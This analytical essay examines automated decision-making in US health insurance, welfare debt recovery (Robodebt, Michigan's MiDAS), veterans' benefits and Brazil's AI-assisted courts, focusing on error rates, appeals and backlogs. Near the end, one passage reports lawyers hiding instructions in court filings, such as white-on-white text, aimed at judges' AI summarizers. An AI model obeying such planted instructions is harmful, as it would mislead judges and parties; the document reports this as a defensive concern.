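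The nH Predict tool predicts how long patients leaving hospital will need rehabilitation or nursing care by comparing each one with a database of earlier patients. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, supplied it for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers cover older people at the government's expense. In STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that managers wanted actual stays to be within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide for planning care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both accounts could be accurate about the formal procedure, but employees with a 1% target have little room to disagree with a prediction.

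A Senate subcommittee found in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The timing suggests that automation contributed, but many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which may explain some of the increase. Families of patients sued UnitedHealth over a prediction tool in November 2023, and other patients sued Humana over the same tool a month later. In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed most of the claims and let those for breach of contract and good faith continue, without deciding whether the tool's predictions were wrong.

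The two systems fail in different ways. PxDx applies fixed rules, so a mistake in the list produces the same wrong refusal every time, but anyone who can read the list can find and correct it. A statistical prediction can be right on average but badly wrong for an unusually frail patient, with no written rule to show why. The model behind it may also learn from past stays that ended because an insurer stopped paying, and treat the length of those stays as the amount of care patients needed.

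### What the reversal rates measure

In their complaint against UnitedHealth, the families allege that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, because appeals overturned more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients challenged. They estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives figures for much larger groups in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025).

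| | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests for prior approval | 6.4% (3.2 million) | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| In-network claims in HealthCare.gov plans | 19% | under 1% | 44% |

In Medicare Advantage, appeals therefore overturned just under 10% of all refusals. The 81.7% figure covers only people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than those who did not and may have sent in documents that the first reviewer never saw. These figures don't show whether the remaining refusals were mostly right or mostly wrong. They also combine refusals by people with refusals that involved software.

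A random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate. The inspector general of the US health department had experts review the files for 250 refusals of prior approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, but it covers all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. An insurer could run the same check on its automated refusals every month.

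### Volume or profit

Insurers handle a large volume of requests, nearly 50 million a year in Medicare Advantage alone, but volume explains automatic approvals better than automatic refusals. Either decision clears a case from the queue, but a quick approval cannot wrongly deny anyone treatment, while a quick refusal can and also saves the insurer the cost of the treatment. Insurers can fairly reply that paying for everything would waste money and raise premiums. Still, an insurer usually keeps the money from a wrong refusal that nobody contests, whereas a hospital gains nothing by missing a cancer. ProPublica reported that when Cigna considered adding one nerve test to PxDx, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

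Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in January 2026 to reduce unnecessary spending, though it had no backlog of reviews to clear. Traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance, had required prior approval for few services, so the pilot creates reviews that did not exist before. In six states, technology companies now use AI to help review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Providers who do not request approval in advance face a review before payment.

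The agency requires a clinician to make any refusal and pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. The companies therefore have a financial reason to refuse, and the quality measures have to be strong enough to outweigh it. Because most states are outside the pilot, researchers could check whether patients in the six pilot states end up in worse health than patients elsewhere, as well as whether Medicare spends less.

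### The three questions

MASAI measured errors among the women who came for screening in its region. Programmes elsewhere still have to measure errors in their own populations. A radiologist reads every mammogram and can disagree with the AI's score, so individual errors can be caught. Nobody can fully reverse a missed cancer, but double reading misses cancers too. The trial makes the risk acceptable by showing that AI-supported reading is unlikely to miss many more. A programme whose results worsen can bring back the second reader if it still has enough radiologists.

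The insurers' systems do much worse. Neither company defended its system with a public error rate for all its refusals. A Cigna doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot notice that the patient's file justifies the treatment, so the patient has to find the mistake. With nH Predict, the patient's family and doctor can often see that the care is ending too soon, but they have to win an appeal while the patient is still recovering. Cigna can correct a wrong refusal by paying later. UnitedHealth can also refund the cost of a nursing home, but only to families who could afford to pay for it themselves, and a patient who went home too early may not make up the lost recovery.

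By this test, it was premature to delegate decisions to either PxDx or nH Predict. PxDx is the simpler of the two and doesn't need machine learning, but it still produces refusals faster than anyone can check them.

### Why screening produced better evidence

Breast screening has an outcome that researchers can measure independently of the first decision. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry later records most of the cancers that readers missed. Insurance decisions have no outcome as clear. If a patient deteriorates after an insurer stops paying for rehabilitation, the cause may be the refusal or the illness. Researchers could still learn a good deal by comparing deaths and returns to hospital among similar patients.

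The comparison group is easier to copy. MASAI's image system assigned women to groups automatically, and an insurer's software could just as easily send a random share of claims to doctors who review the full file without seeing the computer's answer. The insurer would find out within weeks if those doctors were approving many claims that the system would have refused.

Sweden also started with two readers, so it could remove one and still have a radiologist look at every image. An insurer whose doctors already sign off on cases in one second has no spare human review to give up. It could make time for proper review by paying for care until a doctor has completed one, but then the insurer would bear the cost of a slow review, which now falls on the patient.

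The financial incentives also differ. The Swedish Cancer Society and public funds paid for MASAI, and a good result would help hospitals as well as patients. An insurer would have to pay for a trial that might show it owes money to thousands of customers, whose lawyers could use the results in court.

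## What happens to wrong decisions: appeals, delayed discovery and errors nobody contests

A wrong decision may be appealed to the office that made it, or to a tribunal or court that had no part in it, as happened when the US Board of Immigration Appeals sped up its work in 2002. Sometimes an auditor finds the error years later among thousands of others, and sometimes nobody ever contests it. Errors that people appeal are the easiest for an office to count, so managers may be tempted to treat a low appeal rate as a sign of accuracy.

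### Why few appeals can mean many errors

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. One in ten of the people affected by an error appeals, all of them win, and nobody appeals a correct decision. Appeals then correct 100 of the 1,000 errors, and the other 900 remain. Because appeals overturn only 1% of its decisions, the office may conclude that it is 99% accurate.

Two much better offices would see exactly the same thing:

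| Wrong decisions | Share of them appealed | Errors that surface | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| 200 (2%) | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 (1%) | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The number of successful appeals depends on both the error rate and the share of errors that people appeal, and appeal statistics alone don't show how much each contributes. Trends can also mislead, because the number of successful appeals will stay the same if an office halves its errors but writes clearer letters that double the share people appeal.

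Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits that turned out to be unlawful, drew few complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, reports that the scheme affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017. In the same five months, the Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts, or about one for every 600 people, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. Many others probably complained only to the department, but anybody judging the scheme by the Ombudsman's caseload would have thought it nearly faultless.

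### How Robodebt created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied the welfare department with income for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread that annual income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system treated the person as having under-reported their income.

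Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the tax year. She receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

Suppose also, for simplicity, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have lost A$425 of her benefit. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing. Somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual income, so nobody can tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one using the average alone.

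Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year often don't have. Students are an example, because the academic and tax years don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out. Peter Whiteford, the professor who later analysed the scheme's data for the public inquiry, had warned about the mistake in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

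### Who had to do the checking

Before automation, staff carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, according to the inquiry's findings as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. The department forecast 783,000 assessments for 2016–17, about 39 times the earlier annual number, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017).

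The department could work at this speed because it had stopped doing much of the checking. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported that the Ombudsman's first investigation found the project had moved complex fact-finding from the department to the individual. Recipients had to show that they had not under-reported their income, for years going back to 2010–11. If they failed, the department demanded the money. A recipient could therefore be given a debt because they had not responded, and anyone judging the decisions by the number of appeals would assume that a recipient who stayed silent had accepted the debt.

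Proving a debt wrong was hard. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, for some periods, gave no contact number. Recipients had to submit payslips and bank statements online, and often could not settle the matter by phone or at an office. So many people needed help that the department hired temporary staff who lacked the expertise to provide it. Some of the work that automation had removed therefore came back and fell to less qualified people.

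### Why it took four years to stop

Officials knew about the error before the scheme began. The social services department, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

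By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The anti-corruption commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averages, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

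The delay was harmful because the scheme contacted most of the people it targeted after early 2017, according to the Australian Government's response to the inquiry. From that point, it carried out 681,292 reviews under one later version alone. Most of the reviews therefore came after newspapers had explained what was wrong with the method.

Appeals had also exposed the problem. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. When a computer applies the same faulty rule to everybody, a single successful appeal is a reason to re-examine every case, whereas an appeal over a clerk's misreading of one payslip reveals little about other cases. In the invented office above, 100 successful appeals would be enough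 to correct all 1,000 errors if the errors had one cause and somebody looked for it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings and another for publishing them. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

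### The cost of correcting Robodebt

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

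The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. A first class-action settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, but it did not account for what the inquiry later uncovered (SBS). The lawyers appealed, and in June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds all the debts the scheme raised.

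Some of the people due a payment in 2026 had received their first letter ten years earlier.

### Michigan: fraud findings without a person

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed unemployment benefit fraud. The system also assessed the penalties, which state law set as high as 400% (Associated Press, 2017). It examined both new and old claims, including some from 2007, according to Government Technology.

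MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in that period. The state later re-examined them in two groups. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the results for cases the computer decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases in which staff had some part. The agency had reviewed about half of these by May 2017.

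| | Computer alone | Computer with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases re-examined | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Fraud findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

These error rates apply to the accusations of fraud, not to every repayment, because a claimant who had not committed fraud might still have been overpaid by mistake. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though those cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, nearly half the accusations that staff had handled were wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages. Michigan had made much the same mistake as Australia, and staff involved in the process often failed to catch it.

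In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). So 92% of appeals succeeded, almost the same as the 93% in the later review. Appeals can overstate the error rate, as they probably do in Medicare Advantage. In Michigan the appealed cases turned out to be representative, but nobody could know that until the state had re-examined the others. A success rate that high is a good reason to check a random sample at once.

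Many of the accused never appealed. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, so they could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal might need a lawyer. Michigan Public (2015) describes a man who paid a lawyer $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes, and won because there was no evidence of fraud.

Claimants sued the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in 2015. The agency had stopped using computer-only fraud findings that August, and a 2017 settlement of a separate federal lawsuit made the change binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and reports that the claimants in the 2015 lawsuit waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. Their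 lawyer told InsuranceNewsNet she feared that some people whose claims went back a decade would have no remedy (*'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*).

### Backlogs and savings targets

Robodebt was mainly a savings measure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes it as a budget proposal whose projected savings proved unreal. The department did have a backlog of a kind, years of income records that nobody had compared in detail. The project was first called the "PAYG Clean Up", after the Australian system of taxing wages as people earn them. But no applicant was waiting for those comparisons, so the usual argument for speed, that people suffer while they wait, did not apply. The department could have tested the method on a few hundred old cases with almost no harm to anyone. The limit of 20,000 manual reviews a year mattered because it restricted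 how much money the department could recover.

Michigan's motives were more mixed. Claims had surged in the recession of 2007–09, and in 2011 a new law cut the maximum period of benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for software to detect fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The Ford School lists efficiency, less fraud and more revenue as the aims of MiDAS. The agency did have a backlog. A September 2014 report quoted in Government Technology found that tasks from older cases took up a third of its workload. The backlog may help explain why nobody checked the fraud findings, but it can't explain why the agency searched six years of old claims for more of them, because that search created more work. The most likely reason for the search is the money it could bring in.

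Both agencies probably started their schemes to save money, and the schemes made so many errors because so many cases went unreviewed. The agencies also stood to gain when nobody contested an error, as a health insurer does when a patient accepts a wrong refusal.

### Automatic approvals for veterans' families

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses an automated system to approve some claims for the monthly benefit it pays to families of veterans who died because of their military service. The system scans death certificates and application forms, applies fixed rules, approves the claim and writes the letter without human involvement. If the rules do not lead to an approval, the claim goes to an employee, so no applicant is refused automatically. This makes it a much safer design than MiDAS.

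The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated approvals from the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them. Nine had errors that affected payments, such as a benefit for a death unrelated to military service, a wrong starting date, or a missing supplement for a survivor who needed a carer. The best estimate for the whole year is 418 such errors, or about 5%. Because the small sample left a wide margin of error, the inspector general reported only that at least 2% of approvals had such errors and at least $2.7 million was paid wrongly.

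Nearly all the decisions or letters also broke a legal or procedural rule, usually by failing to list the evidence or the findings in the survivor's favour. Some of the faults were trivial, such as items in the wrong order on an internal form. Omitting favourable findings matters more, because those findings bind the officials who decide the family's later claims. Survivors also need the list of evidence to notice when the system has overlooked a document.

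Appeals would have revealed little of this. A family that receives too much has no reason to appeal and may not know about the mistake, while one that receives too little gets a letter that explains too little to reveal the error. An analyst at the agency reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Staff closed the report the same month without changing anything, and the inspector general found the same fault in decisions from late 2025.

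The agency's quality checks missed such problems because its checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the system had followed its rules and reached the right result. Its checklist for manual decisions also covered the evidence and the explanation. VA replied that manual checklists exist to catch variation between employees, which automation does not have. That is a fair reason for using different checklists, but not for leaving the evidence and explanation unchecked.

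VA disputed part of the audit and said its automated decisions met all legal requirements, but it revised the checklist and promised better letters on a new computer platform. The VA Office of Inspector General closed two of its three recommendations in July 2026. The main one, to fix the automation, remained open.

Congress may not have known how much the system decided alone. A 2022 law on veterans' benefits asked VA to explain how it would follow a set of principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plans VA submitted did not mention that some survivors' claims were automated end-to-end. The agency's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirations and did not forbid this.

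None of this proves that employees would have done better. In an audit of cases where VA should have reduced a benefit, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) found that premature closures would cause at least $964,000 a month in improper payments until somebody corrected them. The two audits cover different work, so comparing their totals would not establish whether people or software make more errors.

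### Faster disability claims

VA's much larger disability programme leaves the final decision to employees. Software gathers the evidence and shows which requirements for a benefit a veteran appears to meet. The average claim took 81 days in spring 2026, down from 141 in January 2025, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). VA's backlog, which it defines as claims that have waited more than 125 days, fell below 100,000 and later below 70,000. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that VA partly credits technology. About 600,000 claims in total were still pending in July 2026.

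VA reported 94% accuracy, its best in two years. That figure counts each issue in a claim separately, such as a bad knee or hearing loss. When whole claims are counted, 83% were free of errors, so about one in six contained at least one. An accuracy of 94% per issue would produce that 83% if every claim had three issues and errors were independent (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83). VA prefers the per-issue figure because it shows managers where the problems are, but the whole-claim figure is closer to what a veteran wants to know. Neither figure separates claims that used the software from claims that did not.

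An earlier audit, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, did look at one such tool. According to the audit, VA built it to collect blood-pressure readings because it expected a surge of claims. Employees made the decisions, but 16 of the 60 the office reviewed (27%) were inaccurate or inconsistent, and the tool's summaries lacked some of the needed readings. VA responded that the tool was a prototype and had since improved, Fox News reported.

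At a congressional hearing in July 2026, a VA official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Representative Nikki Budzinski replied that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that the rest had to meet production targets with unreliable tools, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Thomas (2026), the scientist who testified for Congress's audit office, warned in *VA Disability Benefits* that generative AI could make errors harder to detect, since even its designers may not fully understand how it produces an answer. He also expected claims to surge again whenever VA expands the list of illnesses it presumes were caused by military service.

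### Old errors at Social Security

The Social Security Administration has reduced its queue too. It processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). That figure includes every claim processed, whether or not it was decided correctly.

An audit of a smaller part of the agency's work suggests how long errors can last. In June 2026, its inspector general reported on 225 people whom staff had referred for sanctions, which can suspend their benefits. Employees and computer systems had made errors in 168 of those cases, or 75%, according to the Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*. The oldest referrals dated from June 2017, nine years before the audit appeared.

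## Courts: when faster decisions bring more cases

A court that decides cases faster may receive more of them. When AI helps judges draft rulings, the shorter wait makes suing more attractive to people who would otherwise have settled or given up. AI also helps lawyers draft lawsuits. If enough new cases come in, the backlog stays as large as before and the court can no longer manage without AI.

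### How new cases use up the time saved

Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a month. Each takes two hours of a judge's or clerk's time, and the court has 1,900 of those hours a month. It can finish 950 cases a month, so the backlog grows by 50. An AI tool then cuts the time per case to 1.5 hours, including checks and rework. The court can now finish about 1,267 cases a month, and the backlog starts to shrink.

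If filings rise by 27%, the backlog stops shrinking. If they rise by 35%, to 1,350 a month, the backlog grows by 83 cases a month, faster than before the court had the tool. In general, if a tool cuts the hours per case by a fraction s, the court is as overloaded as before once filings have risen by s/(1 − s), so a rise of one third cancels a 25% saving.

By then the court also depends on the tool. The court used to be short of 100 hours a month, which one extra clerk could have supplied. Now that 1,350 cases arrive each month, working without the tool would take 2,700 hours, 800 more than the court has. If somebody discovers a systematic error in the drafts, the court will find it very hard to switch the tool off.

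Only part of the rise in filings depends on the court's own speed. People who sue because waits are short will probably stop suing when waits lengthen again. But cheaper drafting raises filings even if the court refuses to use AI.

Some of the extra cases will come from people with good claims who could not afford a lawyer, including people harmed by wrong decisions that nobody used to contest.

### Drafting tools in Brazil's courts

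Brazil is a good place to look for this effect because its courts have an enormous backlog and have adopted AI quickly. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, reports in *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) that 80.6 million cases were pending at the end of 2024. That was about 4,300 per judge, compared with 145 in Europe, although Brazilian judges closed more than nine times as many cases each as European ones. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts and reports that 81.5% of the projects began in 2024 or 2025.

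The Supreme Court's first generative tool, MarIA, drafts headnotes that summarise rulings, drafts reports on the history of appeals, and makes a first analysis of complaints that another body has disregarded the court's authority, according to *Prestação de Contas da Gestão* (STF e CNJ, 2025), a joint management report by the court and the council. A judge who has just written a ruling can check its headnote in minutes. A mistake in a first analysis is more dangerous, because the judge has not yet formed a view of the case.

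The Superior Court of Justice, a separate court that hears appeals on federal law, uses a system called Logos to draft case reports and decisions. In *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*, Bonin (2026) reported in November that the court would train its justices to use Logos.

The labour courts have ChatJT, which can search all their past decisions and read the documents in a user's own cases. By November 2025, after eight months, it had over 26,000 users and more than a million conversations, according to *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI* by Isabella Ferrari, a federal judge in Rio de Janeiro. That is about five conversations per user per month, so many people probably used it only occasionally. Users had also built nearly 17,000 custom assistants for particular tasks but shared only 429 of them with colleagues. The three most popular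 assistants search case law, summarise documents and draft headnotes.

Galf (2026) interviewed judges and their staff for *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* and found that judges use AI in very different ways. Roberto Corcioli, a judge in São Paulo, moved from a domestic-violence court to a civil court with a huge volume of repetitive cases, and said he would not have moved if he had been unwilling to use AI. His team gives Google's Gemini a long instruction that it reuses across cases and that includes his usual views on legal questions. In complicated cases, he studies the file first and then works through it with the AI. In repetitive cases, the team sometimes enters only the reused instruction and then checks the result against the file.

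Guilherme Madeira Dezem, another São Paulo judge, reads the file and decides before he asks Anthropic's Claude for a draft, because he thinks discussing the merits with an AI first would bias him. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge, encourages her staff to avoid AI. She told Galf that she knows each assistant's weaknesses when they write the text themselves, but that an AI text can look good and be made up. She also acknowledged that her court's caseload is small enough to allow more individual work. The contrast between her court and Corcioli's fits the idea that heavy caseloads lead judges to delegate to AI, but two judges are far too few to establish it.

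Some offices check very little. An assistant in a state court told Galf that a colleague's output and errors had both risen sharply with AI, and that their superior was not reviewing the work carefully. The assistant had also seen a ruling that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. The court corrected it after a party objected.

Outsiders can rarely tell how a judge used AI. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of it. Judges do not have to disclose it. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, describes a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges that permits AI at almost every stage of preparing a decision and leaves disclosure to the judge.

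### Did AI bring the new cases?

By one count, Brazilian courts closed 75% more cases in 2024 than in 2020, while people filed 46% more. These increases alone don't show that AI sped up either closing or filing cases. CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026) gives yearly figures for cases covered by a national target for courts to judge more cases than they receive.

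| Year | Received (millions) | Judged (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 2020 | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| 2022 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
| 2023 | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| 2024 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| 2025 | 29.9 | 30.8 |

In this series the increases from 2020 to 2024 are even larger, at 83% for cases judged and 64% for cases received. But the pandemic kept both numbers low in 2020, and the increases from 2019 to 2024 are 51% and 42%. Part of the growth may also come from a change in how cases are counted. Until 2020 each court calculated its own totals, but the council now applies one method to all of them, according to CNJ (2025).

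The courts' own drafting tools cannot have attracted most of the new cases, because they arrived too late. The Supreme Court launched MarIA in December 2024, and the labour courts followed with ChatJT in March 2025. Some judges were already paying for chatbots themselves, but few litigants could have known that or expected a faster decision as a result.

Lawyers' use of AI is harder to rule out as a cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and filings grew quickly over the next two years. The council's broader count of all new cases rose by 9.4% in 2023, according to Por Dentro de Minas, then by 6.7% in 2024 and about 3.5% in 2025. If AI were the main cause, growth should probably have sped up as more lawyers adopted it. But a change in tax policy hides part of the growth, because governments filed almost 1.2 million fewer tax-collection suits in 2024 than in 2023. Excluding tax-collection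 suits, new cases rose by about 11% in 2024.

Some explanations for the growth in cases predate AI. Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, reports that new cases rose by 61% between 2009 and 2025 while the number of judges rose by only 18%. The state also remains one of the biggest litigants. In the labour courts, new suits grew from 1.89 million in 2022 to 2.47 million in 2025, which Correio Braziliense (2026) links to the economic recovery and to people adapting to a reform of labour law. The 2025 number was still about 19% below the 2016 record, which was set before lawyers had chatbots. New labour suits grew by 14% in 2024 but only 3% in 2025, the year ChatJT came into use.

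Becker and Nogueira (2026) write in an opinion article, *IA amplia litigância predatória e desafia Judiciário*, that lawyers use AI to file cases in bulk. The national statistics do not separate cases that lawyers drafted with AI from the rest, so nobody can say how many of the 40.9 million new cases in 2025 were drafted that way.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing types of case. If AI is increasing filings, they should grow fastest where a lawyer can reuse one text with a few details changed, such as complaints against banks and airlines, and more slowly where each case needs its own evidence. To test whether faster courts attract more cases, researchers could compare districts where waits fell early with similar districts where waits fell later.

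### Rule changes, not AI, explain most of the smaller backlog

Brazil's backlog has shrunk despite the record number of new cases. According to Souza and Cockell (2026), in *Correio Jurídico*, it stood at 75.5 million cases at the end of 2025, down 3.4 million in a year, and courts closed about 110 cases for every 100 that arrived.

Pending tax-collection cases fell by 4.4 million over the same year, more than the total drop in pending cases, so the number of other pending cases rose by about one million. It would have risen by about 1.5 million if one federal court had not closed some 500,000 suits over a workers' severance fund after a Supreme Court ruling.

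The fall in tax cases came from new rules. The Supreme Court and the council told judges to close suits that had seen no useful activity for more than a year, if the debt was 10,000 reais (roughly $2,000) or less and nobody had seized any property or even served the debtor. They also required governments to register a debt publicly with a notary before going to court. According to STF e CNJ, courts closed about 13 million tax cases between October 2023 and July 2025, and new cases fell by 37% in 2024. Municipalities' income from the notary procedure rose by 124%, so the change did not simply free debtors from paying.

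Closing a dormant tax suit frees some staff time but otherwise does little for somebody waiting for a ruling on a pension or an injury. It also lowers the average age of pending cases, which fell from 4 years to 3 years and 7 months by the end of 2025. The tax cases that courts closed that year had lasted more than 8 years on average, so removing them would have lowered the average even if no other case had moved faster. State courts also had a target of judging every case that had been pending for 15 years or more, and they reached 34% of that target in 2025.

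The Supreme Court's backlog fell from 23,999 cases at the end of 2023 to 18,760 in June 2025, according to STF (2025). More than 60% of that fall came before the end of 2024, when the court had only just introduced MarIA. Older AI systems may have contributed, because the court uses them to find groups of similar appeals that one ruling can settle. At the Superior Court of Justice, the number of appeals grows every year, according to STJ. The court mainly blames its role as a third instance that can review any decision of the state and regional federal courts, which a drafting tool does not change.

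AI has probably helped somewhat. When the council asked courts how they had tried to meet the target of judging more cases than they receive, their main answers included generative AI, task forces and extra staff. The target adds to the pressure to use AI because each new filing raises the number of decisions a court must produce. A wave of AI-written lawsuits would therefore increase the demand for AI-written rulings.

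### The argument for acting now

Ferrari argues that Brazil cannot wait for perfect tools while 80 million cases are pending. She uses AI daily as a judge, mainly to improve her prose and try out ideas, and wrote her doctoral thesis on algorithmic discrimination in the judiciary. In her account, judges began using their personal chatbot subscriptions for their cases, and the council had to either ban the practice or regulate it. A ban would have been hard to enforce, because a proficient user leaves few traces, and would have wasted the training judges had already received. The council allowed private subscriptions under conditions that make the judge fully responsible for the result.

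Her point about enforcement is convincing. In the state of Minas Gerais, the court's own AI tool records which judge used it, in which case and with what instructions. Yet a judge's assistant there told Galf that the office still used ChatGPT and similar tools without reporting it. A ban would probably have increased this hidden use.

Her argument from the size of the backlog is weaker because it depends on faster drafting shortening the queue. So far, the largest reduction has come from closing dormant tax cases and discouraging new ones. A member of the National Council of Justice has warned of a "vicious circle", in which AI produces more lawsuits and courts need more AI to answer them. The filing statistics do not prove this, but the number of pending cases outside tax collection rose in 2025, as court AI spread quickly.

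Some courts are already turning to AI to deal with the lawsuits. In June 2026 the chief justice, Edson Fachin, defended the technology by citing 75 million cases and said it would help identify abuses of procedure, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). The council has been developing a system called Atalaia to detect patterns of abusive litigation.

Lawyers have also found a way to exploit the courts' tools. Galf describes filings with hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page, that a judge would not see but an AI summarizer might follow. The council approved a protocol against the practice in June 2026. Checking for hidden instructions takes staff time, which reduces the time the tool saves.

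Brazil is well placed to find out how much AI is helping, because its rules require courts to log AI use automatically. The council could compare how long people wait for a final decision, and how often higher courts overturn it, in similar offices with high and low recorded use. Use of private chatbots would be missing from many of the logs, so some offices that appear to use little AI would actually use a lot.

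### Why most US courts held back

Many American state courts are also short of staff, but far fewer have turned to generative AI. *Courts remain slow to AI adoption* (Warren, 2025) summarises a survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts. About two thirds of courts had been short of staff in the previous year, and only about half of court professionals said they had enough time to do their jobs. 17% of respondents said their court used generative AI, and another 17% said it planned to within a year.

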